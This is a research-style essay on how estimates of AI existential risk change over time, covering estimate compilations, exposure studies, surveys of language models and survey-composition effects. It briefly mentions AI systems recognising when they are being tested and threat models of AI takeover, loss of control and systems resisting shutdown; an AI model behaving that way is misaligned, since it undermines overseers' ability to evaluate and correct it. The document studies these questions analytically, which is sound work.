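Feynman, an AI engineer whom Liron Shapira interviewed, became less worried because prominent people had signed the statement and the issue seemed to be getting attention. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also reacted to how society was responding to the danger. Feynman found it creepy that AI systems had learned to recognise when someone was testing them, but he had predicted this in about 2002.

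Two more changes are known only from other people's accounts. Aird noted in his database that Rohin Shah had put the risk from AI systems working against humans at about 5%, and seemed to have raised this to about 9% in 2020 because he had become more pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI capability. This is the only change tied to a particular kind of scenario, but that scenario was among the oldest in the field. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later considered even his estimate of one in five million "too generous", and doubted that anyone could estimate the risk well.

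### Why lists of estimates mislead

The May 2020 version of Aird's database includes AI estimates from 0.05% to 50%. The 0.05% came from James Fodor and covered only unaligned AI over the next century. Toby Ord's 10% was also for unaligned AI, up to 2120. Paul Christiano's 10% was the share of the future's expected value that humanity loses through the risk of failing to align AI, rather than a probability of catastrophe. If such a failure would destroy half of that value, his 10% corresponds to a 20% chance of failure. He also warned, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

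One person can give several estimates without changing their mind. In a 2014 interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then lowered it to 50% for a truly superintelligent system and gave 60% for AI in general. A contributor to the forum thread *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* put the chance of "doom" in single digits if it meant a sudden takeover that quickly killed everyone, and higher if it covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Bensinger gave more than 95% in 2021, but only if the first AI systems to match top scientists were as opaque as the models of 2020 and nothing had already upended the world order. He was less sure of any unconditional figure. Compiling these as plain P(doom) figures would show changes and disagreements that don't exist.

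News reports can also introduce errors. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at above 10%. The opening summary of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, reports both statements correctly, but the headline combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline. If the risk were spread evenly over time, 10% within a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

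Publicity also affects which estimates become public. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all* that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days. Researchers who had held the same view for years had a reason to state it that week, while colleagues who thought the risk was tiny were less likely to make the news. Changes of mind also attract attention. The economist Noah Smith appeared on the podcast *Doom Debates* in December 2025, and Shapira invited him back for *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot* because his estimate had changed a great deal. A guest whose estimate had stayed the same would have been less interesting, so a collection of public changes will make opinion look more volatile than it is.

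People also adjust their public estimates to suit their audience. Bensinger suspected in 2021 that some effective altruists started with estimates such as 25% or 70%, worried about looking like crackpots, and then found ways to justify something between 1% and 10%. Carlsmith replied that exaggerating out of caution is also a danger, and that he had tried to avoid both errors. Sempere, who was sceptical of high estimates, felt uneasy about social pressure in his own circle.

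Such pressures can change over time. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. After that, an estimate of 20% probably sounded less eccentric. A researcher who said 5% in 2021 and 20% in 2024 might have believed 20% in both years.

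### What stated reasons are worth

Carlsmith's numbers show that the earlier arrival of AI cannot completely explain his change of mind. It would have been more informative if he had published the six premises again.

What people leave out is harder to interpret. Carlsmith describes reading a paper in April 2023 about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, and feeling more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier and Carlsmith had agreed, so he learned nothing unexpected from the paper. It had made an abstract idea vivid, which he noticed only because he remembered the conversation. A detailed essay about AI takeover could raise a reader's estimate in the same way, and she might later sincerely attribute the increase to a flaw in her old reasoning. So Carlsmith's silence about new threat models is evidence that none of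 them played a large, conscious part, but they could still have had a smaller influence.

In 2021, Bensinger asked Carlsmith what would raise his estimate. Carlsmith said he would go higher if his reasons for doubt came to seem weaker, if a large, established body of experts with good quantitative models agreed on a higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead gave one. By May 2022 he had more than doubled his estimate, although no such body or record existed. Only the first condition could have been met, and it is so broad that almost any change of mind would satisfy it. This is only one case, but it is a reason for caution about studies that ask people in advance what would change their minds.

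Carlsmith reported that new ideas had changed his thinking while he was writing. He came to see that AI systems that don't plan, or that work only within narrow limits, might do many jobs. He had also been treating alignment as the task of giving a system goals that would be safe however powerful it became, but came to think it might be enough for the system to behave safely in the situations it actually meets. These were new distinctions among possibilities he already knew, and most of them made catastrophe look easier to avoid. His record is unusually careful, but it includes no estimate from before he drew these distinctions, so we can't tell how much they changed his estimate.

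## Studies that measure estimates around a known exposure

Carlsmith's record has no estimate from before he encountered the ideas that changed his thinking. Researchers who know when people will hear an argument can ask them for an estimate beforehand. Three such studies asked members of the public for a probability, and in their main results the average estimate rose by 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points.

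### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

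*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that 129 people answered before the event and 113 afterwards. The main question was ESPAI's question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, but respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

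The main analysis covers the 89 people who answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Kestin and Soares give no confidence interval, but if everyone who raised their estimate did so by a similar amount, the interval would be about 4 to 9 points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because the median of these answers can only jump from one range to the next.

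The comparison leaves out the 64 people who answered only one survey, so the rise can't come from a change in who responded. But some of the 40 who answered only the first survey may have left because the talk didn't persuade them. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 among those who answered both.

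The people who had heard least about the subject changed most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started at similar levels, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. One would expect this pattern if an argument mostly affects people the first time they hear it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, and someone impressed by the talk may have concluded that she had known very little before. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

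There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual, with a mean estimate before the talk that was three times the 16.2% machine-learning researchers gave in ESPAI 2023, though the added assumption probably explains part of the gap. The assumption also removed a common reason for lowering an estimate. Several forecasters in earlier studies became less worried because society was starting to respond to the danger, and this audience had to ignore that possibility.

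### One argument at a time

A lecture combines many arguments, so its effect can't be traced to any one of them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in August 2024, summarizes each argument separately and lists counterarguments to it. In one argument, people leave most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and so lose control of the future. In another, AI gives some group of people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. These two closely resemble gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, which researchers named the following year. AI Impacts credits most of the arguments to earlier writers, in one case from 2001, and warns that several are different lines of reasoning about the same catastrophe.

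When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers could vote on whether they found each argument compelling. One reader objected in the discussion that all the arguments gave some cause for concern, but to very different degrees, and suggested asking how much each one changed readers' estimates of the odds of catastrophe.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated it and estimated the probability again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If rises and falls were equally likely, an imbalance this large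 between them would occur about 6% of the time.

The poll also included a control argument. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to fear AI, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it may well be a compelling argument about music. That would explain the rating but not the rise in estimates, which suggests that some people change their answers regardless of what they read.

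Counterarguments had a larger effect than any argument. In the first, much smaller poll, participants saw counterarguments below each argument, and 21 lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. This may help explain why estimates fell during the XPT, whose participants heard both sides for four months. It also means that a new threat model could lower some readers' estimates if they first read about it in a critical review.

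The answer format also affected the estimates. People who chose from ranges gave much lower starting estimates than those who typed a number or used a slider, possibly because two of the ranges were "under 1%" and "1–5%". People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice.

Arguments about human activity getting out of hand, including the one about a powerful group, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or agent came next. With only about 45 people per argument, this ranking is unreliable. The argument from expert opinion ranked last. It cites expert estimates of the risk, which are often between 0.4% and 5%. More than half the participants had started above that range, so these figures gave them a reason to lower their estimates.

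### News stories and headlines

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about AI. The group's paper, *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

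Participants also listed events that could cause extinction, before and after seeing the article, without any prompt about AI. On average, 40% either ranked AI higher the second time or named it for the first time. This is the closest any study here comes to recording awareness growth, but the published figure combines the two outcomes, so it doesn't show how many people had newly thought of AI. The first questionnaire also asked everyone for the probability of extinction by AI, so anyone who had never considered it had to do so before seeing the article. The 13.5% therefore isn't an estimate from people unaware of the idea.

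The group has repeated the open question with samples of about 300 Americans. The share who put AI among their three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure, from 2026. People who leave AI out may still have heard of the danger but ranked it lower. Even so, an argument that specialists have known for a decade can be new to much of the public.

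Without a control group, a study can't separate the effect of an article from the effect of answering the same question twice. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided this problem in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see either no headlines or five headlines on one topic (existential risk, present harms or benefits). ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that the sets would differ only in content.

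The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about present harms such as bias and job losses showed no consistent change. Unlike scenario shares, these ratings don't have to add up to 100%, so people could rate one danger higher without rating another lower. The ratings can't be converted into probabilities, and a quarter of a point could mean a different change in belief for each person.

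Tone also affects the response. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with about 1,200 Americans in which a frightening article raised the share who gave AI risk the highest of seven ratings from 2% to 9%. A hopeful article and a mixed one also raised perceived risk, but by less. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect. When an essay on a new threat model changes people's estimates, some of the change may come from its tone.

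These results mostly describe people's views just after exposure. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up its participants, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. At that rate, 3.4 points of its 6.8-point rise would remain.

### AI researchers

Two studies tested arguments on people more like ESPAI's respondents. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Three of the four passages warned about dangerous technology. The fourth, a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline.

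Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. The result can't be explained by everyone already knowing the subject. For example, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves.

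The only evidence of lasting effects comes from long interviews. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted again replied, and gives tentative evidence that the effect was more likely to last among newcomers.

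Gates didn't ask for probabilities, so the interviews don't show how large the lasting changes were, and some people may have been too polite to say that a long conversation had made no difference. The interviews also suggest that most ESPAI respondents in 2022 had already heard of AI safety, since 76% of the interviewees had. Gates chose 92 of the interviewees from researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and AI Impacts surveyed 2021 authors from the same conferences a few months later.

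Knowing who heard an argument makes a study far more sensitive than a repeated cross-section. With 89 people, Kestin and Soares could detect an average change of about 2.5 points. If a tenth of ESPAI's respondents had attended the Harvard lecture between the 2022 and 2023 waves and responded as that audience did, the ESPAI mean would have risen by only 0.6 points. A change in that mean has to be almost four points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

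The long series have other advantages, since they record what people still believe months after reading something and include researchers who didn't choose to attend a talk about extinction. None of these exposure studies tested an idea that was new to the field. They show that familiar arguments can move newcomers' estimates by a few points, but specialists who read about gradual disempowerment in January 2025 already knew many other paths to catastrophe, and nobody measured their estimates before and after.

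### Asking language models of different ages

Large language models might offer a way to recover missing estimates. If a model was trained only on text up to 2024, its answers can't reflect the 2025 paper about gradual disempowerment. Researchers can put the same question to old and new models on the same day, without relying on anyone's memory.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment. He ran every query five times on 6 November 2026. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered the question in 2023 gave between 0% and 70%.

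Newer models did not give significantly higher estimates. The estimated odds rose by a factor of 1.06 with each later year of release (95% interval 0.92 to 1.22). If one model gave an estimate of 10%, that interval would put the estimate of a model released two years later between 8.6% and 14.2%, so a moderate rise remains possible. Newer models agreed more closely with one another. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones.

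These dates are a poor guide to what people had written by then. Kauk used the date on which a model first appeared on the platform he queried, which can be long after its training text ends. Each new model also learns from old text, so a single new paper is a tiny part of what shapes its answer. The oldest model dates from May 2023, after four of the six threat models had been named, and half the models were less than eight months old. The further training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour can also change its stated opinions. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate also rose with price, from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end, a larger difference than any trend Kauk found over time.

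The 241 answers are also not independent judgements. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes ESPAI's published results, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Averaging many independent estimates can improve accuracy because their errors partly cancel out. If the answers mostly repeat the same published figures, averaging them removes very little error, and their close agreement is not evidence that 10% is right.

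Kauk also asked each model for the most likely main cause. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers and competitive pressure 10%, while organisational failures and malicious use together made up about 1%. The 88% measures how often the models chose loss of control, not how much of the risk they attributed to it. If every model had given loss of control 40% and the other three causes 20% each, all of them would have chosen it. There was no "other" option, and gradual disempowerment had no category of its own because the description of competitive pressure included people depending on AI and eventually being displaced by it. The four causes also appeared in the same prompt as the probability question, whereas ESPAI's respondents saw no such list. At least in people, naming the parts of a category can raise its estimated probability.

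Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from their training data. A developer could apply the same method to a threat model by training two otherwise identical systems, one without any text about gradual disempowerment. Any consistent difference between their answers would come from that text, though it would show the text's effect on a language model, not on a reader.

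## How much of a trend is a change in who is asked?

The exposure studies compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. Most of the longer records don't allow this comparison, because different people answered each time, and the pool of AI safety specialists grew several times over between 2016 and 2026. Their average can therefore move by several points without anyone changing their mind.

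### Separating changed views from changed membership

Suppose two surveys ask the same question at different dates, and an analyst sorts the respondents into groups, such as employers. Each group has a share of the respondents and an average view. The change in the overall average then splits exactly into two parts:

change in average = sum over groups of (average share × change in view) + sum over groups of (average view × change in share).

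"Average" here means the midpoint of the values at the two dates, which leaves no remainder when shares and views both change. The first sum is the effect of groups changing their estimates, and the second is the composition effect.

The second question in Bensinger's 2021 specialist survey was about AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. The five respondents from MIRI had a mean of 80%, and the 22 who named another employer had a mean of 27.8%. The mean for all 27 was 37.5%. In the 2020 survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. If a later survey had reached the same mix of employers as in 2020, and both groups had kept their 2021 views, the mean would have fallen to 29.0%.

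The two effects can also work against each other. Suppose that MIRI's share falls in the same way, while the other group's mean rises by six points:

| | Share of respondents | Mean estimate | Effect of changed views | Effect of changed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 18.5% → 2.3% | 80% → 80% | 0 | −13.0 |
| Other employers | 81.5% → 97.7% | 27.8% → 33.8% | +5.4 | +5.0 |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **37.5% → 34.9%** | **+5.4** | **−8.0** |

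Neither group lowered its estimate, and the one that made up most of the sample raised it. The overall average fell because the mix of respondents changed, so the two averages alone would wrongly suggest that specialists had become less worried.

The same method shows how much MIRI's presence contributed to the actual gap between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, whose means were 23% and 40%. Seventeen people in 2021 named no employer, and their mean was 44.6%. If each of the three groups had kept its 2021 mean but made up the same share of respondents as in 2020, the overall mean would have been about 36%. The change in the mix of employers therefore accounts for four or five of the 17 points. MIRI's contribution could be larger, because some of the people who named no employer may have worked there.

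The result depends on which groups the analyst can distinguish. OpenAI staff in the 2021 survey had a mean of about 21%, below the average for people outside MIRI. If more of them had answered a later survey, the mean for "other employers" would have fallen, and the formula would have recorded this as a change in view. Respondents' fields also matter. Astral Codex Ten summarises Müller and Bostrom's early survey as finding estimates of around 20% among people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields, and around 7% among technical researchers. With this 13-point gap, the average moves by 1.3 points if a tenth of the sample shifts from one group to the other.

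### A field of newcomers

Organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. These figures are rough because they leave out academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and include some staff at broader research centres who work on other things. But they are good enough to show that most people in the field in 2025 had joined since 2022.

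The share of staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work also grew, from about a quarter to almost half. Two government bodies founded since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, employed about 125 of the 1,100. Of some 70 technical groups in the 2025 count, only five had started before 2016, and more than 50 had started since 2021.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI ended its technical research programme the same year and turned to advocacy. Both had supplied respondents to the 2020 and 2021 specialist surveys, so nobody could now repeat either survey at the same institutions.

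Technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, even if nobody left, more than half the staff would have arrived within the previous four years, and about two-thirds within the previous six. Research fellowships may bring in newcomers faster. Fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the field's entire staff in 2025, though many of them will work elsewhere.

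Community surveys of the forum LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, also suggest turnover. According to *2022 Survey Results*, respondents' mean age stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014, while a fixed membership would have aged five years. It rose by only about two years between 2016 and 2022, from 28 to 30. In 2022, half the respondents had been in the community for five years or less, and 72% had never taken an earlier survey. Some of this turnover was in who answered the survey rather than who used the forum, since the number of responses fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020 and then recovered to 186.

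### Entry and exit by belief

Turnover matters most when people's beliefs affect whether they join or leave. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which reports on a regular survey of people in effective altruism, asked whether respondents would still have got involved if the movement had not worked on the causes that interested them most. It found that 31.5% thought they probably would not have, while 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have. This suggests that beliefs commonly affect whether people join, but the question covered every cause, including global poverty, so it doesn't show how many joined because of AI.

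Suppose a field has 400 members whose average estimate of total risk is 20%. An essay names a new threat model and changes nobody's mind inside the field, but it persuades 40 outsiders to raise their estimates from 2% to 50% and join. The field's average estimate rises to 22.7%. If the newcomers attribute 60% of the risk to the new threat model and everyone else attributes 10%, the average share rises from 10% to 14.5%. Surveys taken before and after the essay would seem to show specialists responding to it, although both increases came entirely from the newcomers.

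The essay changed 40 people's minds, so at least part of the rise is real, but the 2.7 points shouldn't be treated as a typical reader's response. If 4,000 outsiders read the essay and only those 40 were persuaded, outside readers raised their estimates by an average of half a point. The decomposition can't show how much readers changed their views, because people who join between two surveys have no earlier answer, so their whole effect counts as composition.

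Employers strengthen the selection when they prefer applicants who share their mission, as many AI safety organisations do. People who leave the field because they think the risk is low have a similar effect. If 40 of the original 400 had put the risk at 2% and left to work on something else, their departure would have raised the average estimate from 20% to 22%. MATS, a large research fellowship, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but we can't tell from that figure whether the other fifth were less worried.

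### When newcomers are less worried

Newcomers can also lower the average estimate. When few people took AI risk seriously, making a career of it probably required strong convictions. Once governments and large companies began hiring for such work, people with milder views had more reason to apply.

The effective altruism surveys show this pattern, though they asked how much priority AI should get, not how likely a catastrophe is. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, compared the answers of 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Thirty-six (19.6%) had come to see AI as a top or near-top priority, and seven (3.8%) had stopped seeing it that way. Yet in the full 2017 sample, people who had discovered the movement in 2014 or later favoured AI less than those who had discovered it earlier. Newcomers were therefore holding down the average while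 repeat respondents moved towards AI.

Either pattern could be hidden in the specialist surveys of total risk. The mean estimate rose from 23% in 2020 to 34% in 2026. Leaving aside the differences in wording, suppose that two-thirds of the 2026 respondents had entered the field since 2020, in line with the growth in technical staff. If the veterans still averaged 23%, the newcomers would have to average about 40%, which is quite possible for people who joined because they were worried. But if the newcomers averaged only 15%, the veterans' mean would have had to triple, to 72%.

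The second case is far-fetched, but less extreme versions of it are not. Two-thirds is also probably too high a share of newcomers for a summit of leaders, who tend to have been in the field longer. If only a third were newcomers and the veterans had not changed their minds, the newcomers' estimates would have to average 56%. A breakdown of the 2026 answers by year of entry would narrow these possibilities considerably.

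### Asking the same people again

The most direct remedy is a matched panel, which compares the same people's answers over time. Hurford and Barnett linked each person's answers through a hash of their email address, a code that is always the same for a given address but hard to reverse. This kept respondents anonymous. LEAP has compared matched respondents since 2026.

Dropout can still distort a panel if it depends on what people believe. More committed effective altruists, for example, give AI higher priority and are probably more likely to answer twice. Analysts can check by comparing the first answers of people who returned with those of people who didn't. If the two groups first answered alike, dropout is less worrying, though people who left could still have changed their minds differently afterwards.

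Asking people to remember their earlier views is easier. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined. Of those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk. These answers have the same weaknesses as the 2020 specialists' recollections about "Superintelligence".

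### Reweighting to a fixed population

An analyst can instead weight every survey to the same mix of respondents, as in the calculation that gave Bensinger's survey the 2020 mix of employers. The share of effective altruism survey respondents who described themselves as highly engaged rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that highly engaged people would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, and less engaged people 29.7%. If the same gap existed earlier, the growth in engagement would have raised the average share for long-term causes by only about one percentage point.

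Corrections for ESPAI would probably be small too, at least for gender. AI Impacts found that women, who made up about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2023, took part at about 66% of the overall rate, so they were about 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if their mean estimate of risk differed from men's by ten percentage points, correcting their share would move the overall mean by about a third of a point. ESPAI's move from two venues to six needs the same kind of correction.

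Reweighting can't correct for selection that happens within a group. In the 2019 effective altruism survey, models that included group membership and demographic characteristics explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in how people rated each cause. Most disagreement was therefore between people who were similar on those measures. If the less worried people within each group gradually left, the average level of worry would rise even after reweighting.

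Some characteristics are also poor choices for weighting because beliefs can affect them. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may get more involved in effective altruism as a result. Weighting to hold engagement fixed would then remove part of a real change in opinion from the measured trend.

### Following people by year of entry

The third remedy is to group respondents by the year they entered the field and follow each group through successive surveys. Nobody can join the 2015 group after 2015, so people who later enter the field because of their beliefs about AI risk can't change that group's average, although people leaving the group still can.

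The effective altruism surveys record when people got involved. From 2015 to 2020, people who had been involved longer generally gave more priority to long-term causes. This could be because they changed their minds or because people with other priorities dropped out. Newcomers' priorities also changed. In 2015, people favoured causes that help people or animals now, regardless of when they had joined, but by 2018 even new members were much more favourable to long-term causes. The size of the shift is uncertain because the answer options changed. *EA Survey 2020* warns that even a steady rise in ratings for AI risk could reflect supporters of other causes leaving while people concerned with the long-term future joined.

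A single survey can't replace this kind of tracking. People who join in different years can start with different views, so a gap between veterans and newcomers doesn't prove that the veterans changed. In 2017, newcomers were keener on fighting global poverty than veterans were, which might suggest that people lose interest over time, but Hurford and Barnett found the opposite gap in the 2015 survey.

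| Record | What it measures | Same people at different dates | Reweighting | Comparison by year of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Probability of AI catastrophe | A group from 2016 or 2019, contacted again in 2022 | By venue, gender, region and sector | Organisers could use year of first publication |
| Specialist surveys, 2020 and 2021 | Probability of AI catastrophe | No | By employer, for those who named one | Not from the published figures |
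| LEAP | Impact of AI; catastrophe since 2026 | Yes | By type of forecaster | Only from 2025 onwards |
| Effective altruism surveys | Priority of AI risk | 184 people, 2015 and 2017 | By engagement, age and gender | Yes |
| LessWrong surveys | Probability of global catastrophe in general | Not linked | By age and time in the community | Yes |

ESPAI's group of repeat respondents is the most promising of these for studying the period when researchers named most of the threat models, because only it could show how the same people's estimates of AI catastrophe changed between 2016 and 2022. The comparison would cover only the "extremely bad" question and would leave out anyone who didn't reply the second time.

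Future specialist surveys could directly measure whether people enter the field because of their beliefs about risk by asking when they joined, which argument persuaded them, and how high they thought the risk was at the time. Suppose people who joined because of gradual disempowerment give high estimates, while those already in the field when Kulveit and colleagues named it give the same estimates as before. That would suggest the paper had recruited worried people without making existing specialists more worried. To find out whether less worried specialists had left, the organisers would also have to keep surveying people after they changed jobs.

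## Can the effect of one named threat model be isolated?

A change in the average risk estimate would have many possible causes, even if every survey had reached the same people. To attribute the change to one threat model, an analyst has to know what those people would have answered if nobody had named it.

### The quantity wanted

Let T₁ be the average total risk that a group reports on some date after the naming, and T₀ the average that the same group would have reported on the same date without it. The effect of the naming is

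T₁ − T₀.

Isolating the effect of naming a threat model requires knowing what a group's average risk estimate would have been at the same date if the threat model had not been named. No survey can measure this, because by that date the threat model has a name. Analysts usually substitute the group's average from before the naming, which works only if the average would otherwise have stayed the same.

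### Ideas older than their names

People may know an idea long before anyone publishes it under a name. Carlsmith had heard of learned optimization under an older name by 2018, and in October 2023 ESPAI respondents rated scenarios close to both of the 2025 threat models.

Comparing two surveys understates the effect of an idea that some respondents already knew before the first. Suppose learning of the idea raises a person's estimate by five percentage points. If half of the respondents know it before the first survey and another tenth learn of it before the second, the idea has added three points to the group's average, but the comparison shows a rise of only half a point.

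The name and the idea can also have different effects. If another team would have published the same idea a month later, the first paper made people's estimates change only a month sooner, however important the idea was.

### Other events between the surveys

Both of the 2019 threat models fall between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI waves, as do GPT-3 in 2020 and much other progress in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers in 2016 gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, while those in late 2019 gave it an even chance by 2034. The 2016 respondents also gave AI an even chance of beating professional game testers at every Atari game by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark. A researcher who became more worried between 2016 and 2022 could have been reacting to any of these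 developments.

The gap between the 2022 and 2023 waves is shorter, but the effect of one threat model is no easier to isolate. Grace and colleagues note that the period included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about AI safety and the first moves by governments to regulate AI. One of the letters, the 2023 statement on extinction risk, could have raised or lowered risk estimates. Some readers may have been alarmed that so many experts signed it, while others may have been reassured that the problem was getting attention, as several of the concerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were.

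Even surveys as frequent as LEAP's leave time for other events to affect the estimates. The panel's wave on catastrophic risk closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. When the panel next answers the catastrophe question, its members will have had time to react to the suspension as well as to any new threat model.

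### A rise without a new threat model

A change in how fast someone expects AI to progress can raise her total risk just as a new threat model can. For illustration, treat the LEAP experts' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 (2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid) as the beliefs of one person who considers only those two cases. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her total risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

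She then sees an impressive new AI system and raises the chance of rapid progress to 40%. Her total risk becomes

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%.

Her estimate has risen by almost half, to 5.2%, although she has not heard of any new path to catastrophe and thinks each case is exactly as dangerous as before. She would also have reached 5.2% if her expectations about progress had not changed but she had read about a path outside everything she had considered and given it a probability of about 1.7%.

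A survey that records only her total can't distinguish these two histories. Also recording her estimates of the risk in each case and the chance of each case could help distinguish them. In the first history, only the chance of rapid progress changes, while in the second, the risk within at least one of the cases must rise. This method would remove the most obvious rival explanation, but a new system might also reveal how dangerous rapid progress would be.

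Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years closer, but their estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. Those estimates should have risen if respondents connected speed with danger as the LEAP experts do. Either most of them don't make that connection, or something else reassured them at the same time. If something did, it could also have hidden the effect of a new threat model.

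### Who had heard of the idea

No ESPAI wave asked respondents whether they knew any of the six threat models, and the available substitutes are poor. Zhang and colleagues recorded how familiar researchers were with AI safety as a whole, and found that this did not significantly predict their forecast dates. ESPAI asks how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but the published results for that question conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%, which is impossible if most of them answered above 10%.

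In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests asking respondents what changed their minds over the past year. This question would be easy to add and worth asking, though people often can't tell which of the things they read affected them.

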